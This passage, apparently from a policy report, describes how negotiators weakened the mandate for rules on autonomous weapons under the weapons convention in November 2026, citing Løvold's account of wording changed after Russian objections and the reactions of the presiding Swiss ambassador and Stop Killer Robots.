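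Negotiators removed most of the mandate's content on the final night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which sides with the treaty's supporters, reports that the text still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning on 21 November. By half past three, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

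The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an "instrument", and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended this as progress. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted, and Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. As Løvold describes it, the mandate's agreed wording has no clear content, so the group could still write rules on supervision and deactivation. But Russia or the United States could also block those under the consensus rule.
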